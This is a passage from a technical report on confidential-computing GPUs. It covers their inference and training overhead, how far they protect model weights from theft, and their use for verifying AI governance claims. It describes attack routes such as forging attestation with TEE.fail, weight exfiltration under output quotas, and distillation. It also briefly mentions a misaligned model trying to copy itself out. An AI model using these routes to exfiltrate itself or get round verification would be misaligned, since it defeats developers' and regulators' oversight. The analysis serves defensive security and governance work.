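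Yin and Wang's results vary even more. GLM-4.7-Flash, using its built-in speculative decoding, ran 1.3 to 2.4 times slower on one B300 in confidential mode, with the largest slowdown for a single request. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 8,000-token prompts, ran 1.6 to 1.7 times slower. These ratios correspond to throughput losses of 23–59% for GLM and 36–41% for DeepSeek, so only the low end of the GLM results falls within the 13–27% range in Yin and Wang's summary.

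### Blackwell against Hopper

Verma and Drean put the overhead of unmodified vLLM at about 14% on a saturated Hopper server and 25–30% on Blackwell. They offer these figures for capacity planning, not as the result of one matched test. Their Gemma runs, for example, used different vLLM versions on the two generations.

Confidential computing also slowed kernel launches more on Blackwell, with a measured slowdown of about 3.5 times on the B300 compared with 2.0 times on the H200. When the CPU waited for each kernel to finish before launching another, the slowdown was 3.9 times on the B300 and 2.6 times on the H200.

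Yin and Wang ran the same model with the same number of requests on one GPU of each generation:

| Qwen3.6-27B on vLLM, 128 requests | H200 (tokens/s) | B300 (tokens/s) | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode off | 3,497 | 4,522 | 29% |
| Mode on, default settings | 3,106 | 3,550 | 14% |
| Mode on, overlapping off | 3,133 | 4,104 | 31% |

With default settings, confidential mode reduced throughput by 11% on the H200 and 21% on the B300. The B300 was still faster in every row. Confidential mode halved its lead, but changing one setting restored it. The percentage losses compare each GPU only with itself, so a customer choosing between generations needs the tokens per second and the price.

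#### Why Blackwell loses a larger share

Yin and Wang attribute Blackwell's higher losses mainly to its speed, since the same delay is a larger share of a shorter step. In their figures, however, the delay is also longer on Blackwell. With confidential mode off, a round of tokens for 128 requests takes about 36.6 milliseconds on the H200 and 28.3 on the B300. Turning the mode on adds 4.6 milliseconds on the H200 and about 7.8 on the B300, where the loss is 21%. If it added only 4.6 milliseconds on the B300, the loss would be 14%.

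Faster arithmetic explains only about three of the ten percentage points separating the B300's overhead from the H200's. The delay itself was also longer on the B300. Overlapped scheduling probably caused much of the difference, because it slowed the B300 but not the H200. The comparison is rough, since the vLLM versions may have differed and the figures include startup time.

Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs, which Hopper doesn't, so it better protects a model that spans several GPUs. An eight-GPU Hopper server has lower overhead but weaker protection, and the two overhead percentages aren't directly comparable for a developer worried about probes on the links.

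This explanation doesn't cover Yin and Wang's test, which used one GPU of each kind and so had no NVLink traffic to protect. Blackwell still lost more performance than Hopper, so the cause must be the path between CPU and GPU, the speed of the chip, or the software.

All of these comparisons used unmodified vLLM. Nobody has published results for the same model on both generations with software tuned for each, so it isn't known how much of Blackwell's disadvantage would remain with tuning.

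#### Earlier and newer Hopper results

Many accounts of confidential GPUs still cite an overhead below 7%, a figure from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested three models on one H100 and one H200 with vLLM 0.5.4. Most of the team, including Yin, worked for Phala, and io.net, which sells computing power, helped fund the work.

The figure applies to most typical requests, but not all. When the GPU handled one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.9% of its speed on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200. The time to first token rose by 18–26% on the two smaller models.

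Zhu and colleagues also reported almost no loss for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, but their H100 produced only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. At that speed, a delay of several milliseconds would hardly affect the measurement. The result supports the general rule that relative overhead shrinks as the workload gets heavier, but it can't be used to predict the loss on a fast modern server.

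Later Hopper tests cover a wide range:

- Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4–8% on an H100 with vLLM 0.8.5 and Llama 2 7B. They rented confidential and ordinary machines from Azure, so the two sets of results came from different machine types. Intel supported the study.
- Verma and Drean found 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B on a single H200.
- *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI, includes tests on an H200 NVL, a version of the card that plugs into a PCI Express slot. The penalty was high for small batches and short prompts and fell as both grew.
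- *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) puts the loss at 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100.

The last result is as bad as some Blackwell results. A planner who assumes 7% overhead for Hopper and 25% for Blackwell is comparing old software with new, and probably light loads with heavy ones. The studies that tested both generations are a better guide, even though they relied on single runs.

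### Training

Confidential.ai reports a training overhead of 10–13%, and Tinfoil reports 18–32%. Part of the gap is a matter of units. Asad and Grunseid give the increase in the time per training step, while Verma and Drean give the loss of throughput. The following table converts both:

| Training run | Eight GPUs | Increase in step time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 43B mixture of experts | B200 | 11% | 10% |
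| Asad and Grunseid, 41B dense model, 16-bit | B200 | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41B dense model, 8-bit | B200 | 24% | 19% |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | B300 | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 42% | 30% |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | H200 | 22% | 18% |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 48% | 32% |

The conversion removes only one or two percentage points of the difference for Confidential.ai's headline runs. More of the difference comes from what each company included in its range. Asad and Grunseid leave the 8-bit run out of their headline range, but its 19% loss falls within Tinfoil's range.

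Two of Tinfoil's four runs use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. LoRA reduces the arithmetic in each step but not the commands and data transfers around it, so their fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the step's time. In the two runs without LoRA, Tinfoil's measured overhead narrows to 18–21%.

Tinfoil's full fine-tuning on B300s still lost almost twice as much performance as Confidential.ai's 16-bit run on B200s. At those rates, a job that normally takes 30 days would take about 38 days on Tinfoil's setup and 34 on Confidential.ai's. The companies also used different models and training software, so it's unclear which difference matters most. Tinfoil ran each test once per mode, and Confidential.ai doesn't give its number of runs.

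Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Tinfoil's H200s lost 18% or more without encrypting that traffic, so encryption can't be the only source of overhead in confidential training. Lost bandwidth also can't fully explain the 8-bit run, where a step took 24% longer. The largest bandwidth loss measured between B200s was 18%, which would make a step take 22% longer if it consisted entirely of communication.

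They recommend 16-bit training over 8-bit, suggesting that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step and leaves communication as a larger part of it. In their test, however, the 8-bit step was already slower than the 16-bit step with confidential mode off, at 14.5 seconds compared with 13.95. A better-tuned 8-bit run might behave differently.

These tests also can't show which generation trains more efficiently in confidential mode. Verma and Drean trained Gemma on Hopper and Llama on Blackwell, so the model changed along with the GPU.

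### Results by workload

In the table below, a comparison is controlled if the testers kept the server, model and software the same and changed only confidential mode, with or without TDX. Each row compares a GPU with itself, but no comparison between a Blackwell row and a Hopper row is fully controlled. The table labels figures that the source gives as a rise in latency.

| Workload | Software | GPUs | Overhead | Comparison with mode off |
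|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024-token answers | Patched SGLang | B300s, number not given | 1.0–7.5% | Controlled, according to Nvidia; repetitions unknown |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | Patched SGLang | 8 B200s | 2.8–3.6% | Controlled and repeated |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | Patched SGLang | 4 B200s | 1.5% | Controlled and repeated |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | Patched SGLang | 8 B200s | 14.4% | Controlled, one run |
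| Tinfoil's best result with tuned software | TensorRT-LLM | B300, 1 or 8 | About 1% (latency) | Controlled, generally one run |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 request | Unmodified vLLM | 8 B300s | 118% (latency) | Controlled, generally one run |
| Kimi K2.6, 128 requests | Unmodified vLLM | 8 B300s | 32% | Controlled, generally one run |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | Unmodified vLLM | 1 B300 | 21% | Controlled, one run |
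| Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | Unmodified vLLM | 1 H200 | 11% | Controlled; repetitions unknown |
| Llama 2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | 1 H100 | 4–8% | Not controlled: different rented machine types |
| Training 41B and 43B models | Megatron | 8 B200s | 10–19% | Controlled, repetitions unknown |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B | NeMo AutoModel | 8 B300s | 21–30% | Controlled, one run |
| Fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B | NeMo AutoModel | 8 H200s | 18–32% | Controlled, one run |

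## Can these features protect model weights?

Confidential mode mainly lets a developer that accepts the overhead have another company run its model without being able to copy it. The protection is strong against other cloud customers and fairly strong against administrators who attack through software. It is weak against an organisation that can open the server, and it does little about the developer's own dishonest employees or users who imitate the model by training on its answers.

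The performance studies don't test these protections. Asad and Grunseid assume the security guarantee holds and measure only its performance overhead. The evidence on security comes from published designs, the vendors' lists of what the protections don't cover, and researchers who have broken parts of the system.

### Where the weights exist in plaintext

The table follows the weights from training to shutdown on a B200 or B300 server that uses the key-release flow in Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*:

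| Stage | State of the weights | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Training and final adjustments | Usually plaintext on the developer's machines | Staff with access, and anyone who breaks in |
| Storage and delivery | Encrypted | Nobody without the key |
| Key release | Still encrypted, while the key travels to the VM | Whoever controls the key service or its rules |
| Loading | Plaintext to software in the VM; encrypted in the server's memory chips and the bounce buffer | Software in the VM |
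| Inference | Plaintext in GPU memory and compute cores; encrypted on PCI Express and NVLink | GPU programs that the VM launches, and anyone able to probe inside the GPU's package |
| Teardown | The GPU wipes its copy; the encrypted file remains on disk | Nobody without the key |

Confidential mode covers only the last few stages of a model's life cycle. The design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) points out that a model trained outside a TEE exists in plaintext before anyone encrypts it, and that one insecure backup can defeat all later protection. A developer can destroy the plaintext copies as soon as it encrypts the model, or train inside a TEE from the start. Training the largest models inside a TEE is hard on Blackwell, because training across several confidential VMs has to use the slow path through the CPUs.

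A thief can also steal the encrypted file and keep it until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher, so the developer is still exposed to a server's operator after the server is shut down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. If each site has its own key, a key leaked from one site can't decrypt the files at the others.

### Another tenant

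Ordinary virtualisation already separates customers who share a server. In confidential mode, a customer who breaks out of their VM and takes over the hypervisor still can't read another customer's weights. Customers in confidential mode also don't share a GPU, and the GPU clears its memory before the next customer receives it.

A previous tenant could leave malicious code elsewhere in the server. In 2019 the firmware-security company Eclypsium found flaws, which it named Cloudborne, that let an attacker plant such code in a server's baseboard management controller. The code remained after the operating system was reinstalled and the cloud company gave the server to another customer. Nvidia warns that a compromised controller can give an attacker a lasting foothold that is difficult or impossible to detect. Blackwell GPUs block the controller's access to customer data, so the code shouldn't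 be able to read the weights from the GPU, though it could still switch off the machine.

Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, describes a more recent demonstration by Eclypsium and Nvidia of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. This is a risk to the model's integrity, and it isn't evidence that anyone has extracted weights from a GPU in confidential mode. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it benefits from concern about this risk. Still, the demonstration is a good reason to attest as much of the server as possible, since GPU attestation alone doesn't cover the management controller or the host's firmware.

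Researchers have also found ways for a program to corrupt data in a GPU's memory. Eclypsium describes one such attack, GPUHammer, as part of a wider pattern of weaknesses appearing in several layers of AI infrastructure at once. The 2026 findings concern GDDR6, a type of memory common on workstation cards. The B200 and B300 use HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 uses the newer GDDR7, so those findings don't establish whether any of the three is vulnerable.

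### A cloud administrator

Nvidia calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for companies that provide models, and it is also the risk that confidential mode addresses most directly. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design stops a host administrator from reading the VM's memory, taking unencrypted weights from a disk or attaching ordinary debugging tools. Independent evidence partly supports this. When Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host on an H100 server, they learned something about the pattern of activity but obtained no weights.

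CPUs have a worse record. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several flaws in the technologies that confidential VMs depend on:

- CacheWarp (2023) was the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection using only software.
- TDXdown and Heckler (2024) affected Intel TDX.
- HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights from a TEE.
- In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor. It could let someone load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

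HyperTheft comes closest to the theft developers fear, but it targeted models protected by a CPU's TEE, so it doesn't show that weights leak from a GPU. The other flaws matter because the CPU holds the decrypted weights while they load and attests to the software that handles them. Vendors can often repair such flaws with firmware updates, but an update protects a developer's weights only if the developer's key service withholds keys from machines that haven't installed it.

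An administrator might not need to attack the TEE at all if the key service runs in the same cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Easy to set up, often with built-in attestation rules | The cloud company can technically reach the key, and so can anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account |
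| A server that the developer controls | The cloud company can't change the rules | The developer has to build it securely, check attestation correctly and protect the connection |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected boundary | Difficult to engineer, particularly if the TEE has no lasting storage |

If a developer's adversary is the cloud company, the first option removes much of the protection that confidential mode provides. An administrator could copy the encrypted weights from storage and have the key service decrypt them, without touching the GPU. The second option is the most practical for Blackwell today because existing key brokers support it.

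An administrator can also observe how busy the model is and stop it at any time. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's confidential inference product, lists traffic timing and size among the remaining risks, along with side-channel attacks on TEE hardware. These attacks use indirect signals, such as timing, to learn something about secret data.

### An insider at the model's developer

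Confidential mode keeps out the operator, but some of the developer's employees have legitimate access. They may handle the weights before encryption, build the VM image or edit the rules for key release. If an engineer hides a backdoor in an image and the developer approves that image, it will pass attestation. Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal option gives even less protection against insiders.

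The hardware can still support internal controls. If a TEE generates the key and never releases it, no employee can take a copy. Reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical image, let a second person confirm that the approved image matches the code reviewers read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for particularly risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights.

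Even with these controls, some researchers need to run their own code on the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for weights. From level 3 up, no employee may read the weights directly. Staff use reviewed interfaces that make copying difficult, work in a room with no network connection, or run any code on a server that strictly limits how much data can leave.

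RAND gives an example of the last option in which each researcher may take out 1 GB a month and at most 50 accounts have this quota. Suppose a model takes up 1 TB at 16 bits per weight. RAND warns that a 4-bit copy, which would take up only 250 GB, could still perform well. One researcher would need almost 21 years to take out this copy, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. If all 50 accounts used their full quotas, they would take out about 60 times that limit, so a developer should enforce the total limit as well as the individual quotas.

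Confidential mode doesn't limit the outgoing data rate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for the highest of RAND's security levels, calls for hardware at the boundary to cap that rate. The cap would hold even if every other defence failed, and it would also slow a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought the limits could prevent theft without much inconvenience, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Sites differ in how much text they have to send out, which explains part of the disagreement. In Asad and Grunseid's main test, a server with eight B200s produced about 2,500 tokens per second from a model with 229 billion parameters. At four bytes per token, that is 10 KB per second. A 4-bit copy of the model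 is about 115 GB, which would take more than four months to send at that rate. A site with 1,000 such servers sharing one limit would need an allowance high enough to send the copy in just over three hours. Output limits therefore suit internal research much better than a large public service.

They also work only because weights are large. They can't stop an engineer from memorizing a model's architecture and leaving with it. RAND (2026) has since extended its framework to cover protecting algorithms.

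### An organisation with physical custody

Two months after Nertney and Mandakolathur published the Blackwell version of their paper, researchers showed that current servers don't meet its goal of resisting probes on the memory bus.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, tested an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack required physical access to the server, control of its system software and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, so defenders of TEEs could argue that only a well-funded laboratory posed a threat. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already succeeded on servers with the older DDR4 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, which current servers use.

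The researchers extracted attestation signing keys from Intel machines that had passed attestation as fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from software inside a confidential VM on AMD machines, even though AMD had recently added a feature to prevent this general type of attack. They then passed Nvidia's GPU attestation by presenting a report from a different computer, while the workload ran without TEE protection.

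A stolen attestation key is a serious threat to weights because the thief doesn't have to attack the GPU. The thief can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine confidential VM, and a key broker that accepts the forged evidence will send that machine the decryption key. Putting a hash of the GPU reports in the CPU's evidence doesn't help, since the thief can sign that evidence too. The thief can also use the stolen key to forge evidence on other machines, so a developer that accepts any genuine Intel processor is exposed to physical attacks on servers it has never used.

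#### How the vendors replied

Intel's notice of 28 October 2025, *TEE.fail*, lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Intel maintained that such physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that AMD also published an advisory, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory, so a full repair would require new hardware. Nvidia's 2026 threat model, written after TEE.fail, states that confidential computing doesn't protect against physical attack, which is more cautious than the goal in the 2025 paper.

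Chuang and colleagues don't report a test on Blackwell, but the GPU generation makes little difference because they defeated the CPU's evidence without attacking the GPU's hardware. Thiergart and colleagues write that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE. The B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested has a Xeon 6 processor, one of the families in Intel's notice. A Blackwell server with such a processor has the same weakness until its owner installs one that Intel has redesigned.

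Chuang and colleagues recommend that a developer either verify that the server is in a secure data centre or release keys only to individual processors it knows are in secure places. Both precautions help against an outsider who buys a server and attacks it at home, but neither stops the organisation that owns the approved building from attacking the servers inside it.

The GPU is probably harder to attack physically than the CPU's memory, because the GPU's HBM is sealed inside the package. This gives a developer only limited protection, since a thief would target the CPU's memory instead.

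### Renting GPUs or installing the model at a customer's site

The same hardware therefore gives a developer very different protection in a rented data centre and on a customer's premises:

| | Rented cloud GPUs | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the server | Cloud staff and contractors | The customer |
| Threat that the hardware handles best | Administrators and other tenants | The customer's IT staff, if they attack only through software |
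| Value of location checks | High, if the cloud company guards its buildings well | Low, if the customer is the adversary |
| Who sees prompts and answers | Can be the developer, if it runs the service | The customer, not the developer |
| Blackwell hardware with public evidence | RTX PRO 6000 at Google; B200 and B300 servers elsewhere | RTX PRO 6000 in Nvidia's example validation |

A cloud company has physical custody too, but it risks losing many customers and usually limits which employees can approach the machines. A single dishonest technician would have to get equipment past the guards and control the server's software. With those safeguards, confidential mode can mean that only the few people with both physical access and control of the software could steal the weights, rather than a large operations staff. The choice of machine still matters, since Google's RTX PRO 6000 machines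 lack SEV-SNP.

Running a model at a customer's site reverses the situation. In June 2026 Nvidia published a reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' own virtual machines, with key-release software from the security company Fortanix. Nvidia says confidential computing protects both parties, unlike the two existing choices. Serving a model through an online interface keeps the weights safe but requires the customer to send out its data, while handing over open weights keeps the data safe but means the developer gives up control of the model.

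Nvidia writes in the conclusion to the same documents that the design protects the model from the infrastructure, the data owner and the platform operator. When the server is on a customer's premises, the customer has physical access to it and may also own the infrastructure and the data and operate the platform. Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attack, so the claim holds only if the customer doesn't open the machine or give someone else the chance to.

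This may be enough for many products. A bank that runs a model under contract has a lot to lose by stealing it, and technical protection can deter casual copying. The design is a poor choice for a model whose theft would endanger the public, or for a customer under the influence of a hostile state. In either case, the developer should keep its strongest model in buildings it can inspect and offer the customer an older or smaller one. Nvidia's example validation also used the RTX PRO 6000, a much smaller product than the eight-GPU B200 servers that the largest models need.

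### What laboratories have published and deployed

Anthropic published its paper in June 2025 with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The paper describes principles for a confidential inference system but doesn't report that Anthropic runs Claude in one. In the design, a small program inside the TEE receives the encrypted weights, obtains the key and runs the model. The program contains no secrets, so the developer, the cloud company and the users can inspect its source code. It also doesn't depend on a particular model, so the developer can release new weights without changing the program or repeating its security review.

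The paper treats a group of connected GPUs as a single device and leaves the links between them out of scope. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink now covers much of that gap within one server.

Cohere sells a product called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the model runs in a confidential VM using TDX or SEV-SNP, the GPU is also protected, and Intel's attestation service checks the evidence. Cohere warns that side channels and attacks requiring deep physical access remain possible.

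Apple's deployment mainly protects users' requests, and the account of SpaceXAI protecting weights this way comes from Nvidia, which sells the GPUs. The public record shows that laboratories consider the technology usable, but there is much less public evidence about how well a finished system resists someone trying to steal the weights.

### Blackwell and RAND's security levels

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights. RAND expected a major improvement from it but judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't ready for production, when Nvidia's first general release for the H100 was only a few months old. Companies now run the technology commercially, so the judgement about readiness is out of date, but RAND's security requirements still apply.

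Confidential computing belongs to level 4 in RAND's scheme. A system at this level should withstand most operations by capable state-backed groups, and level 5 is for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what RAND requires of a TEE at both levels, and Blackwell meets the requirements only in part:

| RAND's requirement | Blackwell in 2026 |
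|---|---|
| The TEE protects against physical attacks | Not met: Nvidia and Intel exclude such attacks, and TEE.fail broke the CPU's protection |
| The TEE generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights | Possible with custom software, but common designs keep the key in an outside broker |
| The TEE runs only code that the developer has specified, audited and signed | Partly met: attestation can check the VM's image, but customers can't audit Nvidia's closed firmware |

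A guarded building can compensate for some of the missing physical protection, but the developer then relies on the guards and the people who hire them, rather than the chip, for that protection. RAND also requires four independent layers of security at level 4 and eight at level 5, and each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. A TEE can be one of these layers, but it can't replace the others.

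Thiergart and colleagues aim to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They want the GPU to block the host's access without relying on the CPU, and to resist tampering wherever it holds plaintext, including its memory and compute cores. They also want developers to test a sample of GPUs before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the security features work. Blackwell already has a hardware root of trust and encrypted links between GPUs, but it still relies on the CPU to block the host's access.

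Thiergart and colleagues identify another weakness in current designs generally. Even if software may run only approved operations, it can leak data when an attacker combines them in a harmful order. Ascend-CC, a research design published in 2024, addresses this by attesting the sequence of tasks, and it also removes the CPU from the trusted part of the system. Developers could instead combine many operations into a few larger GPU programs and verify that none of them can leak the weights. That wouldn't require changes from Nvidia, but it would make the software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to press for hardware changes now because chips take years to design.

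### Flawed software and careless key rules

A serving program such as vLLM depends on many libraries, and a bug in any of them could expose the weights to an outsider, even on a server that passes attestation. Nvidia says confidential computing doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image, adding only what the model needs and allowing connections only to necessary services. This conflicts somewhat with performance, because the fastest confidential setups use recently patched versions of complex software that few people have had time to review.

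Mistakes in the key-release rules can be just as costly. Three of the errors that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe would undo the protection of a correctly working GPU:

- The rules still accept an old image after the developer has withdrawn it because of a security flaw.
- Too many employees can edit the rules, so an attacker needs to compromise only one of their accounts.
- They accept requests from somewhere other than the approved TEE.

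An old image is as easy to overlook as old GPU firmware, and an operator that has kept a copy can start it again. Developers should therefore remove the old image's approval as part of every security update. They should also log each use of the key so that they can spot unexpected requests.

### Copying a model through its answers

A user can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. The new model can approach the original's abilities without the user obtaining the original's weights. The GPU can't distinguish this from ordinary use, because the user sends valid requests and receives answers they are entitled to.

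Limits on output speed prevent weight theft much better than they prevent distillation. RAND gives 100 tokens per second as an example of a limit for one account. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so even a compromised model that sent out its own weights as text would need about 37 years to transmit a 250 GB copy at that rate. In one month, however, the same account could collect 259 million tokens of output, which is enough to train a smaller model on a particular skill. The smaller model may be much weaker than the original, but whoever trained it can use it without the developer's restrictions.

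RAND recommends detecting and blocking users whose requests look like distillation, including groups of accounts that act together. A developer that serves its own model can do this. When the model runs on a customer's premises under Nvidia's architecture, the developer doesn't see the prompts or answers, which makes the arrangement attractive to the customer. The monitoring would have to run inside the VM, as part of the attested software, and report only totals or warnings. The customer controls which reports leave, so the developer has to settle what will be reported in the contract and the key-release rules before it delivers the model.

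## Can they support hardware-based verification for AI governance?

A developer protecting its weights uses attestation to decide whether to trust somebody else's server, whereas in AI governance the operator has to convince a regulator or treaty partner that its own chips did what it declared. Blackwell's features can help a provider show which model a particular server runs, but not that a country has no other servers. Enforcing a limit on training therefore also requires a chip count, inspections and other evidence from outside the hardware.

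### Claims an outsider might want to check

The evidence needed depends on the claim being verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals separately with where computing hardware is, whether known hardware is being used for a large training run, and whether model evaluations are authentic. The table below divides the problem a little further. In it, "trusted software" means a program that both sides have reviewed and that the CPU measures when the VM starts.

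| Claim | What Blackwell attestation supplies today | What trusted software could add | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | A signature that traces back to a secret fused into the GPU, plus firmware hashes | Regular checks across a whole fleet | Detection of physical tampering and stolen keys |
| The chip is where the operator says | Nothing about location | Timed, signed replies to a nearby server | Exact positions |
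| It runs a particular model or program | GPU firmware; the CPU's evidence covers the VM's software | A hash of the weights, taken as they load | Assurance that nobody took over the program after launch |
| A required evaluation took place | Nothing specific to evaluations | A test program that signs the score with the model's hash | A judgement on whether the test was good enough |
| A training run used a stated amount of computing | No count of operations | A counter in the training software | Reliable counts across thousands of GPUs |
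| No undeclared run took place | Nothing | Continuous records from every enrolled chip | Evidence about chips that never enrolled |

Blackwell supports the first claim best, and does so without confidential mode. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* explains that the company's fleet-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects attestation evidence from Blackwell GPUs in ordinary mode. A regulator could therefore ask for proof of identity without asking the operator to accept slower training. In ordinary mode, however, the host can read and change everything the GPU works on, so the regulator can't rely on this evidence to learn about the workload.

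Confidential computing could let testers evaluate a model without seeing its weights and without revealing their questions to the developer, who could train on them. The weights and questions would both go into a TEE, where a program that both sides have approved would run the test and release only the signed score. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the privacy software organisation OpenMined. If the signed score also includes the model's hash, a regulator can later check that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The signature can't show that the test was demanding or that the testers brought out the model's full abilities.

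### Example: an approved model answers the public

Suppose a regulator allows a company to offer a chatbot only if the chatbot runs a model that has passed an evaluation. The company serves the model from eight B200s in one confidential VM and doesn't want the regulator to see the weights.

The two sides start by writing down the approved configuration. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a reasonable starting point. It records the GPUs' model, number, firmware and mode, the hash of the VM's image, and the policy for the software agent inside the VM. For this purpose, the record also needs *H*, the hash of the weights that passed the evaluation. The proof could then work like this:

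1. The company starts the approved image, and the CPU measures it.
2. A loader inside the image hashes the weights and stops if the result isn't *H*.
3. The VM creates a signing key. It puts a hash of the public key, the regulator's nonce and the GPU reports into the CPU's evidence.
4. The regulator checks the evidence and publishes the public key.
5. For every request, the VM signs the prompt, the answer and *H* together.

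The regulator never handles the weights. It knows that the approved image loads only the approved model, so proof that the image is running is also proof that the model is the approved one.

The signatures in step 5 prevent a simple fraud. Without them, the company could keep one properly attested server for the regulator and answer the public from a different model. Users could check the signatures, but most won't, so the regulator should send its own test requests through the public service. If a share *u* of answers comes from an unapproved server, the probability that *n* random test requests all miss it is

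(1 − *u*)ⁿ

With *u* = 1%, 300 requests reduce this probability to about 5%. With *u* = 0.1%, the same reduction takes about 3,000 requests. The company must not be able to recognise the regulator's requests, or it could send them all to the approved server.

The signature covers the prompt because a machine outside the VM could add hidden instructions before forwarding a request. The approved image must also reject LoRA matrices and other add-ons, which can change a model's behavior without changing *H*.

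Existing tools can start the VM and collect and verify its evidence, but somebody would still have to write and audit the loader's check and the software that signs answers. Performance is unlikely to be an obstacle, since large models on patched software mostly run a few per cent slower. The scheme suits models that fit on eight GPUs.

The company's physical control of the server is harder to deal with. The TEE.fail attack forged CPU evidence with cheap equipment, and a company that did the same could attest to one model while running another. But a national regulator can visit without warning, question employees and impose fines. With those powers to supplement attestation, verification by a national regulator is the governance use that Blackwell supports best today.

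### Example: a cluster stays below a training limit

Now suppose that two states agree to cap training at 10²⁶ operations per model, and one of them declares a cluster of 10,000 B300s. Yin and Wang measured about 1.57 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on one B300. At that speed, the cluster would reach the limit in

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 1.57 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.4 million seconds, or 74 days.

Real training runs are slower because GPUs wait for data and for each other. At 40% of the measured speed, reaching the limit would take 184 days, so the cluster's operator could still break the agreement within a year.

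The state declares one run, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, and the other state wants proof that the declaration is true. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 60% of the limit.

#### Records across machines

A confidential VM holds at most eight GPUs, so the cluster has 1,250 VMs, each with information about only its own share of the work. Trusted training software in each VM would have to sign a record of the model's size, how many tokens it processed, and when. The verifier would then add up the records.

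The records also need hashes of the weights at the start and end of each run. Otherwise the state could declare two separate runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations but start the second from the weights that the first produced. Each run would be legal, but the final model would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Comparing hashes isn't enough, because the state could hide the link between the runs by changing a single weight, which changes the hash. The software must therefore only train models that start from fresh random numbers or from weights that already have a record.

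The operator can also restart some GPUs in ordinary mode and use them without any record. To allow for this, the verifier can treat every unrecorded hour as if the GPU had run at full speed. If records are missing for 5% of the year's GPU time, the unrecorded work amounts to at most

10,000 × 0.05 × 31.5 million seconds × 1.57 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

That brings the total, including the declared run, to 8.5 × 10²⁵, which is still below the limit. The records therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as the verifier knows how many chips there are.

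#### Chips outside the scheme

The declared run leaves 4 × 10²⁵ operations before the model reaches the limit. A GPU working at 40% of the measured speed performs about 2 × 10²² operations a year. The state could take the model past the limit by copying the finished weights to about 2,000 undeclared GPUs and continuing training there for a year, and the records of all 10,000 declared GPUs would still be flawless.

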